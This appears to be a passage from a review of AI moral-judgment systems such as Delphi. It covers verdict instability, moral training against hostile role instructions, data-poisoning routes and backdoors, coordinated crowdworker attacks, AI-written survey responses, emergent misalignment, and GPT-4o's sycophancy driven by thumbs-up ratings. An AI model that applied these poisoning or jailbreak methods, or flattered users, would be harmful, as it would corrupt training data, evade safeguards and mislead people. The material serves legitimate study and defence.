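Most of these studies find that at least some models change their verdicts for reasons that have little to do with the case, and several find large differences between models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* is an exception, because its models' choices remained stable under paraphrase. In studies that compare several kinds of change, rewording a detail affects verdicts less than changing the whole presentation.

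The studies' numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count individual verdicts that flip, while Sauter and Schirmer measure changes in an average rate. If a model approves of 50 out of 100 actions, and after a rewording approves of exactly the other 50, its flip rate is 100% but its average approval rate is unchanged. Elkins and Chun use the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which depends only on the two most extreme wordings.

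The studies also mostly use dilemmas and quarrels on which reasonable people disagree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts are least stable in such cases, so these rates are not a reliable guide to queries about atrocities. A model may condemn genocide every time even if its verdicts on minor quarrels change.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Elkins and Chun found a 20-point gap between wordings for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and a 47-point gap for the version without reasoning. Four reasoning models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the form of the question changed. In Kim and Flanigan's study, asking models to reason briefly before answering raised the share of answers they abandoned in response to misleading notes from 37.1% to 50.7%. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out what a sentence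 means, which negation makes harder, but also lets it build an argument around a false hint. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and different kinds of reasoning.

### Does moral training help?

These studies tested finished models, so they can't show which part of the training made a verdict stable or unstable. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained models and compared them before and after. His main model was Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights.

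The training used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more in any single round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The opponent started from a simple policy of copying the model's previous move. Singh gave different copies of the model different rewards. One earned only the payoffs of the game, and another also earned a reward for moral moves. For a third, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the moral reasoning behind each move from 0 to 4, and the reward was:

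reward = game payoff + 0.5 × reasoning score

Singh then tested the models on 30 short stories about subjects such as corruption and whistleblowing. Each story offered four actions, which the research team had rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and other faults, with lower scores being better. Before some of the tests, Singh added one of five hostile role instructions, which told the model to put results above principles, defer to a supposed authority, play a fictional character, adopt an inverted morality or switch off its ethics.

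| Training of the 27B model | Score without attack | Average worsening under attack | ETHICS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.048 | 0.162 | 78.0% |
| Game payoffs only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 77.5% |
| Payoffs and a reward for moral moves | 0.035 | 0.032 | 66.5% |
| Payoffs and a reward for moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.031 | 66.5% |

Moral rewards removed about four fifths of the damage, while playing the game for its payoffs alone removed almost none of it. The improvement is more impressive because it carried over from a simple game to stories about quite different problems.

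A second experiment tested whether the moral content of the reward was responsible. It used 205 stories and five training runs per condition, and some copies of the model also received hostile role instructions in a quarter of their training games. Under attack, the original model worsened by 0.175, while the one rewarded for moral reasoning worsened by 0.030. A copy given the same hostile instructions but random rewards worsened by 0.168, so exposure to attacks was not enough by itself.

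The result for moral moves is harder to explain. Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so there was little behaviour to correct. In the second experiment, only 10 of 3,040 recorded moves qualified for this reward, yet the model worsened by just 0.045 under attack. Singh suggests that rare rewards can still steer training in a useful direction. But this reward differed from the random one in frequency as well as moral content, and Singh did not test a rare reward with no moral meaning. The evidence that moral content matters is stronger for the reasoning reward, which had the same range as the random one and was given just as often.

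Fictional role-play remained a problem. In the second experiment, the score of the model trained on moral reasoning rose from 0.045 to 0.167 when the instruction named a well-known ruthless character. This was still better than the original model's 0.280, but it was a large deterioration. An unnamed fictional character had almost no effect on the trained model. Famous characters would be easier to imitate because pretraining text presumably contains a lot about how they speak and act. In a smaller version of Gemma with 9 billion weights, moral training gave no protection against the named character, although it worked well against the other attacks.

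The loss of accuracy on ETHICS is too large to put down to chance, even with only 200 questions. Singh checked that the model was still answering in the required format, so its verdicts had really changed, though it isn't clear why. The 9-billion-weight model instead improved slightly, from 81.0% to 83.5%. At 27 billion weights, the model that best withstood hostile instructions agreed with people's moral labels less often than the original did, so a developer choosing between the two by ETHICS score would pick the one that is easier to corrupt.

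Singh's rewards came from the rules of a game and from scores given by another AI model, Claude, rather than from crowdsourced judgments. Nobody checked Claude's scores against human opinion. The trained models may partly have learned to write the kind of reasoning that Claude scores highly. Singh's results make it plausible that some kind of moral training can protect a model against hostile instructions, even when the training contains no such instructions. Singh did not test whether labels like those in the Norm Bank would have the same effect.

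## How training data can be corrupted

A false example in the training data can change a model's verdicts for every later user, whereas a hostile instruction in a query, like those in Singh's experiments, affects only that conversation. Users cannot see the false example. Adding such examples deliberately is called data poisoning. Workers can do similar damage unintentionally by answering carelessly or pasting in a chatbot's answers.

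### Where bad data can get in

| Point of entry | Who can use it | What they control | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment | Text without a label | Filtering and all later training |
| Paid annotation | Workers who pass the entry tests | Labels on the items they receive | Screening, control questions and votes |
| User feedback | Any user | Ratings of the model's answers | The developer's choice of what to use |
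| Learning from conversations | Any user | Both the queries and the replies | Very little, if the model learns at once |

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much pretraining text an outsider could alter through public comment sections. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies most of the documents in open pretraining collections. Of these pages, 3.4% had comments. They then inserted test comments into saved copies of pages. About 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of documents, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large open collection.

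Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted opinions. False moral claims look much more like opinions than like gibberish, so rewriting would probably miss many of them.

Paid annotation is harder for an attacker to infiltrate, because they have to get hired, but it gives them direct control over labels. User feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, requires no hiring, and it can distort a model's training even without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Someone who asks whether it was right to read a partner's messages may well rate "yes" higher than "no", and a model trained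 on such ratings learns to approve of what users have done.

### Tay and Delphi+

The usual example of a system corrupted through conversation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to learn about language from the people who talked to it. According to Fortune (2016), pranksters, many from the forums 4chan and 8chan, started offensive conversations with Tay within 24 hours, and it was soon producing racist and sexist tweets. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack and admitted to a "critical oversight".

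Tay is weaker evidence of corrupted learning than its fame suggests. PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believe that users told Tay to repeat phrases after them and that it then added the phrases to its vocabulary. A bot that repeats an insult on request has a badly designed feature, but it may not have learned anything. The conversations corrupted Tay only if it went on to insult people who had not asked for it, and Lee did not say how many of its tweets did so. If Tay did learn from these conversations, the users who prompted it also supplied its training data.

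Users of the public demo supplied the extra queries for Delphi+, but paid crowdworkers labeled them. Jiang and colleagues chose queries partly by how often users had typed them, so a group of trolls could have pushed a racist query into the training data by repeating it. Because the workers would have labeled it, the query would have helped make the model less racist.

This protection depended on the workers. They were correcting Delphi's answers rather than writing their own, so a worker who clicked through without reading would have confirmed its mistakes. Keeping every worker's label instead of taking a vote would also have preserved any false labels.

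### What a vote of three can stop

Suppose that honest workers all agree about a query with two possible answers, and that each of three voters answers falsely with the same probability, independently of the others. The stored label is wrong if at least two of them answer falsely, so the majority-vote formula gives these results:

| Workers answering falsely | Wrong labels without a vote | Wrong labels with three votes |
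|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

At a 10% error rate, the vote removes almost three quarters of the errors. At 30%, it removes just over a quarter, and above 50% it adds errors.

The calculation fails if one person runs several accounts and can have them answer the same query. Suppose someone controls 10% of the accounts. If the platform assigned accounts to queries at random, the vote would still keep the error rate at 2.8%, however closely the accounts cooperated. But workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks. If the accounts always answer queries together, they cast all three votes on 10% of the queries, and 10% of the labels are wrong, the same rate as without a vote.

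An attacker can also give false answers on only one subject. Someone who labels queries about roommates and weddings honestly and lies only about immigrants will have a low overall error rate, but might still control most of the labels on that subject.

Workers with no connection to each other can also make the same mistakes if they use the same tool. If all three voters paste each query into one chatbot, and that chatbot mislabels 10% of queries, the vote again leaves 10% of the labels wrong, because all three votes come from the same source.

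### When the crowd is partly software

Crowdworkers were using chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task, recorded their keystrokes and ran a classifier on the summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30% when workers received no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use them and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half.

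The rate of AI-assisted answers now seems to depend heavily on the platform. In surveys with 250 participants, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform widely used for academic research, gave AI-assisted answers, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. This is a problem for anyone who wants to repeat Delphi's data collection, because most of its judgments came from Mechanical Turk.

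Software can also complete a survey without a human participant. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that played a different invented person in each trial. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to the person it was playing. For example, it correctly named far fewer state capitals when playing someone who had left school early.

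Westwood showed that such a respondent can pass the checks, but not that many are already in use, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reply to Westwood*. Survey platforms keep long-term records of their members and check their devices, so a fake respondent would also need a credible history. The objection is a good one, although two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Xu and Malkin found no participants using software that operates a web browser by itself.

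Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports more reassuring figures. A detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a human, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific made the detector and paid for the study. Detectors may also miss the most sophisticated cases. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing text detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than guessing against agents that imitated a whole person. Those agents still behaved differently from people across a survey, and combining several of these differences improved detection.

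Most of this evidence concerns writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. A worker who only clicks "wrong" or "not wrong" gains less from using one. The Social Chemistry workers wrote their rules of thumb in their own words, the kind of task where rates of chatbot use have been high. But they finished by 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the Norm Bank is probably almost free of AI-written rules. A similar dataset collected today would not have that advantage.

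AI answers may be sensible and still make the data misleading. The 2023 follow-up found that such answers were high-quality but too similar to each other. Suppose people split 60–40 on a question, and 30% of the answers come from a chatbot that always sides with the majority. The recorded split is then 72–28, because 0.7 × 60% + 30% = 72%. The dataset exaggerates how much people agree, and anyone who uses it to study human morality is partly studying the output of an earlier language model.

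A developer might never notice that chatbots had written some of the training labels. Alizadeh and colleagues found that labels generated by a model often worked about as well as human ones for training, so contaminated data could still produce a model with reasonable verdicts. If chatbots also wrote some of the test labels, the model's accuracy might even rise, since it would get credit for agreeing with other models. But it would still be false to claim that the data record what people judge to be wrong.

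Researchers who find AI-generated answers in crowdsourced data don't always remove them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones. Most of the 44 recognised them by an AI-like style, a subjective test, and only five used automatic detectors. About one in seven kept the answers without treating them differently.

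### How much bad data it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a few bad examples can corrupt a model even when the training dataset is large, at least for one kind of attack, the backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model output gibberish. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere.

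In one experiment, researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

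Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

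Delphi is descended from T5. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on T5 in which as few as 100 poisoned examples gave arbitrary words and phrases a negative tone. Social Chemistry's workers supplied thousands of examples each on average, so one dishonest worker could have supplied far more than 100 poisoned examples.

Such a worker would have found it much harder to make Delphi rate theft as acceptable, because the Norm Bank contains thousands of honest labels that mark stealing as wrong. A rare trigger phrase appears in few or no honest examples, so little or nothing in the data contradicts the bad ones. The danger is probably greatest for unusual phrases and subjects the data rarely covers, which hostile users also exploited in the public demo.

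The share of bad data does matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The results approximately followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a were 1, halving the corrupted share would halve the damage. The fitted a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces this kind of damage, but it did not reliably stop Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

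It isn't clear whether larger models are less vulnerable to corrupted training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), planted behaviours succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Graf and colleagues found a different pattern when they planted text favouring one company over a competitor. After training on instructions and safe answers, their smallest model retained about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million weights retained less than 15%. The two studies planted different things. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a chatbot's full safety training.

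Attackers can also target preference ratings, because these train the reward model that shapes an assistant's answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that an attacker had to mislabel roughly 5% of the ratings for a backdoor to carry through to the assistant. An outsider would struggle to control that many ratings, though perhaps a group of workers acting together could. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of such attacks did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The 5% may therefore reflect a fixed number of bad ratings, in which case larger datasets would offer less protection than the percentage implies.

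Bad examples about one subject can also affect a model's behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the code was the same but the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

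One explanation is that the model had learned to act like an assistant that doesn't care about its users. If moral labels work similarly, a batch of labels that mark cruelty to one group as acceptable might make a model crueler in general. But Betley and colleagues used long answers from a chatbot, and a label such as "it's okay" conveys much less about the character of whoever gives it. Testing this would require an experiment with corrupted Norm Bank labels.

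### What the defences cost

Every defence depends on telling bad answers from good ones. Developers can check answers to factual questions against the truth, but they can usually compare answers to moral questions only with other people's answers, so they can easily mistake an honest dissenter for an attacker.

**Screening workers** keeps out many careless workers and fake accounts, but it also leaves fewer people, each with more influence over the result. Social Chemistry's qualification process, for example, ended with a small and mostly white group. Mechanical Turk's workforce was already demographically narrow, so screening may not have caused the imbalance, but it didn't prevent it. An attacker who passed the screening would also have supplied a larger share of the labels than in a bigger group.

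Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), the survey company's account of its own practice, describes identity checks that rely on a US phone number, public records and a stable location. Homeless people and recent immigrants are more likely to fail these checks. Delphi's errors about human rights were concentrated on similar groups, so the checks could exclude some of the workers best placed to correct those errors.

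**Control questions** have answers that the developers already know. Some only test attention, for instance by telling the worker to choose the third option. These don't reduce diversity, but Westwood's AI respondent passed almost all of them. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that careful and coherent answers are no longer reliable evidence of good data.

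Control questions about morality might catch more dishonest workers, but they also reject honest ones. Suppose 90% of honest workers give the expected answer to each of five questions, and their answers are independent. Only 0.9⁵, or 59%, will get all five right, so a developer who requires a perfect score will reject 41% of honest workers. Choosing questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether genocide is wrong, reduces the number of honest workers rejected. But an attacker who wants to corrupt the labels on one subject can answer those questions correctly too.

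**Tracing sources** means recording where each web page came from and which worker gave each label. If a worker turns out to be dishonest, the developer can delete all their labels and retrain the model. Developers can also use the records to find accounts with suspiciously similar answers. Unlike screening, tracing excludes nobody in advance, but workers may hide an unpopular opinion if they know it can be linked to them. With web text, developers may be tempted to trust only established publishers, which would remove planted comments along with the views of ordinary people who write in comment sections.

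Keystroke records, which Xu and Malkin recommend, can show that an answer arrived all at once, but not why. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some had obviously used a chatbot. But a person writing in a second language might paste in a translation of their own opinion, and a strict rule against pasting would exclude them too. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, measures against AI use reduced it but didn't necessarily improve the data.

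**Weighting annotators** gives more influence to workers who seem reliable. If a worker is right with probability r on questions with two answers, and workers make independent errors, the best weight for that worker's vote is:

weight = ln(r / (1 − r))

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% worker outvotes five 60% workers. This works well for labelling photographs of cats, but on moral questions developers would usually have to estimate a worker's accuracy, r, from how often the worker agrees with the others. Someone with a minority religion or unusual political views would then get a low weight for answering honestly, while a large enough coordinated group would get a high one.

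Checking whether workers agree with themselves would be fairer. A developer could ask the same question twice, some time apart and in slightly different words, and give less weight to workers who contradict themselves. This would catch people who click at random without penalising consistent dissenters. It would do little against determined attackers or software like Westwood's, which kept a record of its earlier answers.

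## What a model's moral verdict is evidence of

Suppose the developers have kept every false label out of the training data. A user types "reading my partner's private messages" and the model outputs "it's wrong". The user could treat this output as evidence for four different claims, and each one needs an extra assumption:

| Claim | Extra assumption |
|---|---|
| The model outputs "it's wrong" for this wording | The text on the screen came from the model, and not from a filter or a forger |
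| The people who labelled the data would call the act wrong | The model predicts their judgments well in cases like this |
| Most people in a wider population would call it wrong | The labellers judge such acts much as the population does |
| Reading the messages is wrong | The population's opinion of such acts is a good guide to what is wrong |

Inferring from the output that the act is wrong requires all four assumptions. Even if each independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only about a 66% chance that all four were true.

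### From the output to public opinion

A screenshot of a Delphi verdict is evidence about only one version of the system and one wording of the query. Two versions of the site gave opposite verdicts on abortion, and rewording a query about genocide reversed the result. A screenshot may also show corrected text rather than the model's own output, because the Allen Institute added filters to the website after the launch.

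Delphi matched its crowdworkers in 92.8% of test cases, so a typical verdict is good evidence of what they would say. A surprising verdict is much weaker evidence. Suppose a test contains 1,000 horrifying acts, of which the labellers would condemn 990 and accept 10 because of an unusual justification. A model that matches the labellers on 93% of each group will class as acceptable about 69 acts that they would condemn and 9 that they would accept. Only 9 of those 78 verdicts, or 12%, match the labellers'. The verdicts that people share online are mostly surprising ones, so they are weak evidence of what the crowd thinks.

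The labellers' moral judgments may also differ from other people's. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which philosophical intuitions collected from crowds were surprisingly stable across demographic groups. If everyday moral judgments were equally stable, using a narrow group of labellers would matter less. But Delphi's verdict that eating with the left hand is normal in India shows that this stability has limits. Labels can also become outdated, as Talat and colleagues point out, and most of the Norm Bank's labels date from 2020 or earlier.

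In a study described in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and his co-authors asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then compared the predictions with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlation was high, but the predictions clearly differed from the average ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

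A high correlation can hide such errors because it depends on whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rated four acts at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rated them at −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation would be a perfect 1 although every rating was wrong. Both models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a user who learns from a chatbot that people would disapprove of an act shouldn't assume it is also right about how strongly they would disapprove.

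### When majority opinion is a good guide

An eighteenth-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet helps to show when majority opinion is evidence of the truth. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and each of 101 people finds it with the same probability, independently of the others. The majority is right about 98% of the time if that probability is 60%, but only about 2% of the time if it is 40%.

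A shared prejudice can push the probability that a person judges correctly below one half, and then asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgments from those places could predict local opinion perfectly and recommend discrimination. They also quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can look absurd in the next, and mention past justifications of slavery and homophobia.

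Someone who thinks "wrong" means "what my society condemns" doesn't need to assume that majorities are good guides. But that view implies that the first people to condemn slavery in a slave-owning society were mistaken until enough others agreed, and few people are willing to accept this.

Widespread agreement may still be some evidence that a moral judgment is right. Jiang and colleagues point to research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and they hope that machines can learn what those systems share. The case for trusting agreement is strongest for acts such as killing for fun, but few people need a model's verdict on those except to test whether the model works.

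### Rawls's competent judges

John Rawls tried to specify which judgments deserve trust. His 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* asks whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests, and whether rational inquiry can establish that it is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* traces the paper to his doctoral dissertation, in which he turned from analysing the meaning of moral words to describing a general method of moral decision making.

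The method has four steps:

1. Identify competent judges.
2. Collect their considered judgments, which are the ones they make under conditions that favour good judgment.
3. Find principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same judgments.
4. Test the principles, for example by asking whether competent judges accept them after open discussion and whether they help to settle cases that still divide people.

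Rawls requires a competent judge to have at least average intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, a willingness to weigh reasons and reconsider, and a sympathetic understanding of other people's interests. He did not select judges by their moral opinions, because that would decide the procedure's results in advance. Developers who reject workers for giving the wrong answers to moral control questions are partly selecting judges by their moral opinions, though they may have good reasons for doing so.

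Rawls's conditions for considered judgments are stricter. The workers who wrote rules for Social Chemistry, the source of most of the Norm Bank, met few of them:

| Rawls's condition | Social Chemistry's workers |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or lose from the outcome | Mostly met, since workers judged strangers' situations |
| The case is a real conflict of interests | Partly met, since many situations came from real posts but others from short stories |
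| The judge has examined the facts and heard everyone concerned | Not met, since workers read one sentence, usually from one side |
| The judge feels certain | Unknown, since the Norm Bank records no confidence ratings |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree | Mostly unknown, since most rules had one annotator |
| The judge responds to the case without consciously applying a principle | Doubtful, since the instructions asked for general rules |

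Not hearing both sides is probably the most serious problem, because someone who reads only "punching a friend who stole from me" doesn't know whether the friend stole anything. Asking workers for general rules is a subtler problem. Rawls wanted judgments about cases so that he could look for the principles behind them, but the Social Chemistry workers often supplied the principles themselves.

Later philosophers also set a high standard for considered judgments. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes them as those people make in idealised circumstances and without errors. Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that they are not intuitions, if an intuition is a belief not inferred from anything else. If Rettig is right, quick reactions are the wrong kind of evidence for Rawls's method, however many a developer collects.

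Jiang and colleagues defend their use of Rawls partly on practical grounds. Nobody could carry out his procedure on a large scale in 1951. Cognitive scientists began to try it in small laboratory studies about fifty years later, and crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it possible to use far more judgments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned whether the judges in such studies are competent, but reply that the studies are compelling evidence that bottom-up methods can reliably describe patterns in people's moral judgments. This supports using Delphi to describe opinion, but Rawls also wanted a reasonable way to settle conflicts, which a reliable description of people's judgments doesn't provide.

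Developers could meet more of Rawls's conditions by paying workers to judge each case more carefully, reading both sides of a dispute and stating how confident they are. At 15 minutes per case and $15 an hour, one judgment on each of the Norm Bank's roughly 290,000 separately labelled actions would cost about $1.1 million. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but hearing from everyone concerned would still be impossible for most cases taken from the internet.

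Delphi also stops before Rawls's third step. Its weights reproduce judgments, but it supplies no principles that anyone could discuss, accept or reject. Jiang and colleagues associate using principles to correct people's mistakes with Rawls's 1971 work, but his 1951 paper already contains a version of this idea. One test in that paper is whether a principle still seems reasonable when it conflicts with some of the judges' considered judgments.

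Rawls later developed this into reflective equilibrium, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, also requires people to consider a wide range of arguments and theories. For example, someone may believe both that lying is always wrong and that it is fine to lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding. They must give up one belief, and they should consider the arguments for each before deciding which. Delphi-Hybrid similarly drops verdicts that conflict with others, but it selects which ones to drop by adding up weights, and nobody considers whether the surviving verdicts have better arguments behind them.

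### Description and prescription

Talat and colleagues accept that a model like Delphi might be useful for describing a population's moral views. They argue that if it is used this way, its makers should justify it like any other new method in social research, by comparing it with surveys, fieldwork and behavioural experiments. They object to models issuing verdicts instead of describing opinions. The verdict "It's rude", unlike the description "Most of these workers would call it rude", ranks the act below its alternatives and gives the reader a reason not to do it. They therefore consider any system that outputs such verdicts normative, whatever its makers intend.

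They find support in the first Delphi paper, which called the Norm Bank a textbook for teaching machines. A system that only describes opinion doesn't need moral lessons. Talat and colleagues also noted in their preprint that three of the paper's authors had marked the outputs they considered approximately correct, including the advice that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee. Marking that advice as approximately correct goes well beyond reporting what crowdworkers think.

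Jiang and colleagues reply that they designed Delphi to predict judgments, not to prescribe moral truth. They also released the Norm Bank without endorsing everything in it. This would be a good reply if the website had displayed something like "about 80 of 100 US crowdworkers would call this rude", which is a prediction that a survey could prove wrong. The website included instructions to read Delphi's verdicts in roughly this way, but the verdicts were still worded as "it's rude".

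The reply also fits poorly with how Jiang and colleagues tested and repaired the model. Their human-rights test measured Delphi against an ideal of equal rights, whereas a purely descriptive test would have checked whether crowdworkers agreed with each statement. If most crowdworkers had denied homeless people a right, an accurate description would have to include that. Jiang and colleagues openly want to correct shared prejudices, and most people would probably agree with the corrections. But once its makers have adjusted a model towards better opinions, it no longer simply describes the opinions people hold.

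Talat and colleagues also argue that a model which issues moral verdicts creates and reinforces norms. Suppose 60% of people think an act is wrong, and each new generation of the model leads a tenth of those who disagree to adopt the majority view. After five generations, 76% will think the act is wrong, although nobody has offered a new argument. If the developers collect new labels each time, the data will seem to confirm the earlier verdicts. Many people are exposed to machine verdicts. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* says people send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day and warns that any moral leaning in ChatGPT could affect society as a whole.

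Jiang and colleagues agree that morality varies between societies and changes over time, so they recommend that developers keep consulting people from many cultures and use principles to correct shared biases. This might prevent a model from preserving the opinions of 2020 forever, but it wouldn't remove the pressure towards agreement, because each updated model would still give many people the same verdict.

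Talat and colleagues call a moral system derived from existing judgments "populism without democracy". It relies on majority opinion but gives dissenters no part in the decision. In a debate, a dissenter can demand reasons and may change people's minds, as campaigners against slavery eventually did. If a model learns only the result of past debates, the next dissenter has nobody to persuade. This objection is strongest where a verdict triggers a decision that people can't appeal, such as the refusal of a loan. It is weaker for a website, where a verdict can start an argument instead, as many of Delphi's did.

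Talat and colleagues object that conflicting judgments make for a self-contradictory moral system. This objection also holds, because Delphi has no step that resolves the conflicts. The contradiction arises only when a model has to turn divided opinion into a single answer. A model could avoid it by reporting the split, since "60% of people object and 40% don't" is consistent.

### Who answers for a verdict

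If a colleague calls a dismissal unfair, the manager can ask why, and the colleague can defend the judgment or withdraw it. Talat and colleagues argue that this is impossible with Delphi. Someone could in principle hold the crowdworkers to account for their own moral judgments, but the model recombines their words into new verdicts that they don't know about and can't control. Talat and colleagues describe the resulting voice as "conveniently not a voice of any particular person, organization, or company".

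According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a single medical ethicist trained an older system, MedEthEx, by judging cases such as a patient who refuses treatment and rating how strongly four duties applied to each possible response. The program then worked out a procedure that explained all of these judgments and used it to predict what the ethicist would advise in new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. But a doctor who doubted its advice would at least know whose judgment it approximated, and could ask that person.

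A society can still hold people legally responsible for a model, for example by fining the company that sold it or the bank that used it, just as it can hold a carmaker responsible for a faulty seat belt. Talat and colleagues mention that European data protection law lets citizens challenge some automated decisions. But they worry that a moral verdict hidden inside a larger system would be hard to contest on grounds of principle, because the people affected wouldn't know which norm the system had applied to their case.

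Legal responsibility therefore solves only part of the problem. A court can order a bank to pay compensation, but no one considered the applicant's case and concluded that refusal was right. Jiang and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They describe Delphi as an experiment and leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor should ever give people direct ethical advice.

### Moral beliefs on another's word

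Philosophers disagree about whether people should adopt moral beliefs on another person's word, even when that person is reliable. Few people object to relying on a stranger for non-moral facts, such as when the next train leaves. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without thinking about the issue further.

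Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why something is wrong well enough to explain it in her own words and to judge similar cases herself. If someone asks why she refuses a steak, she can only mention her friend. She also isn't responding to whatever makes eating meat wrong, such as animal suffering.

Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why Eleanor's behaviour seems strange if there are moral facts that some people know better than others. One difficulty McGrath raises in her work on moral expertise is that nobody can independently check a supposed expert. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the next day's weather, but people testing a moral adviser mostly have to see whether the advice agrees with what they or others already believe.

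Critics reply that relying on others is often sensible. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) points out that people regularly seek moral advice, for instance when they suspect self-interest is distorting their judgment. Karen Jones's *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999) describes a man who often fails to notice sexism and would do well to trust the women he lives with, who notice it more reliably. David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that someone who ignores a more reliable adviser increases the risk of wronging other people, and that avoiding that risk matters more than reaching one's own conclusions.

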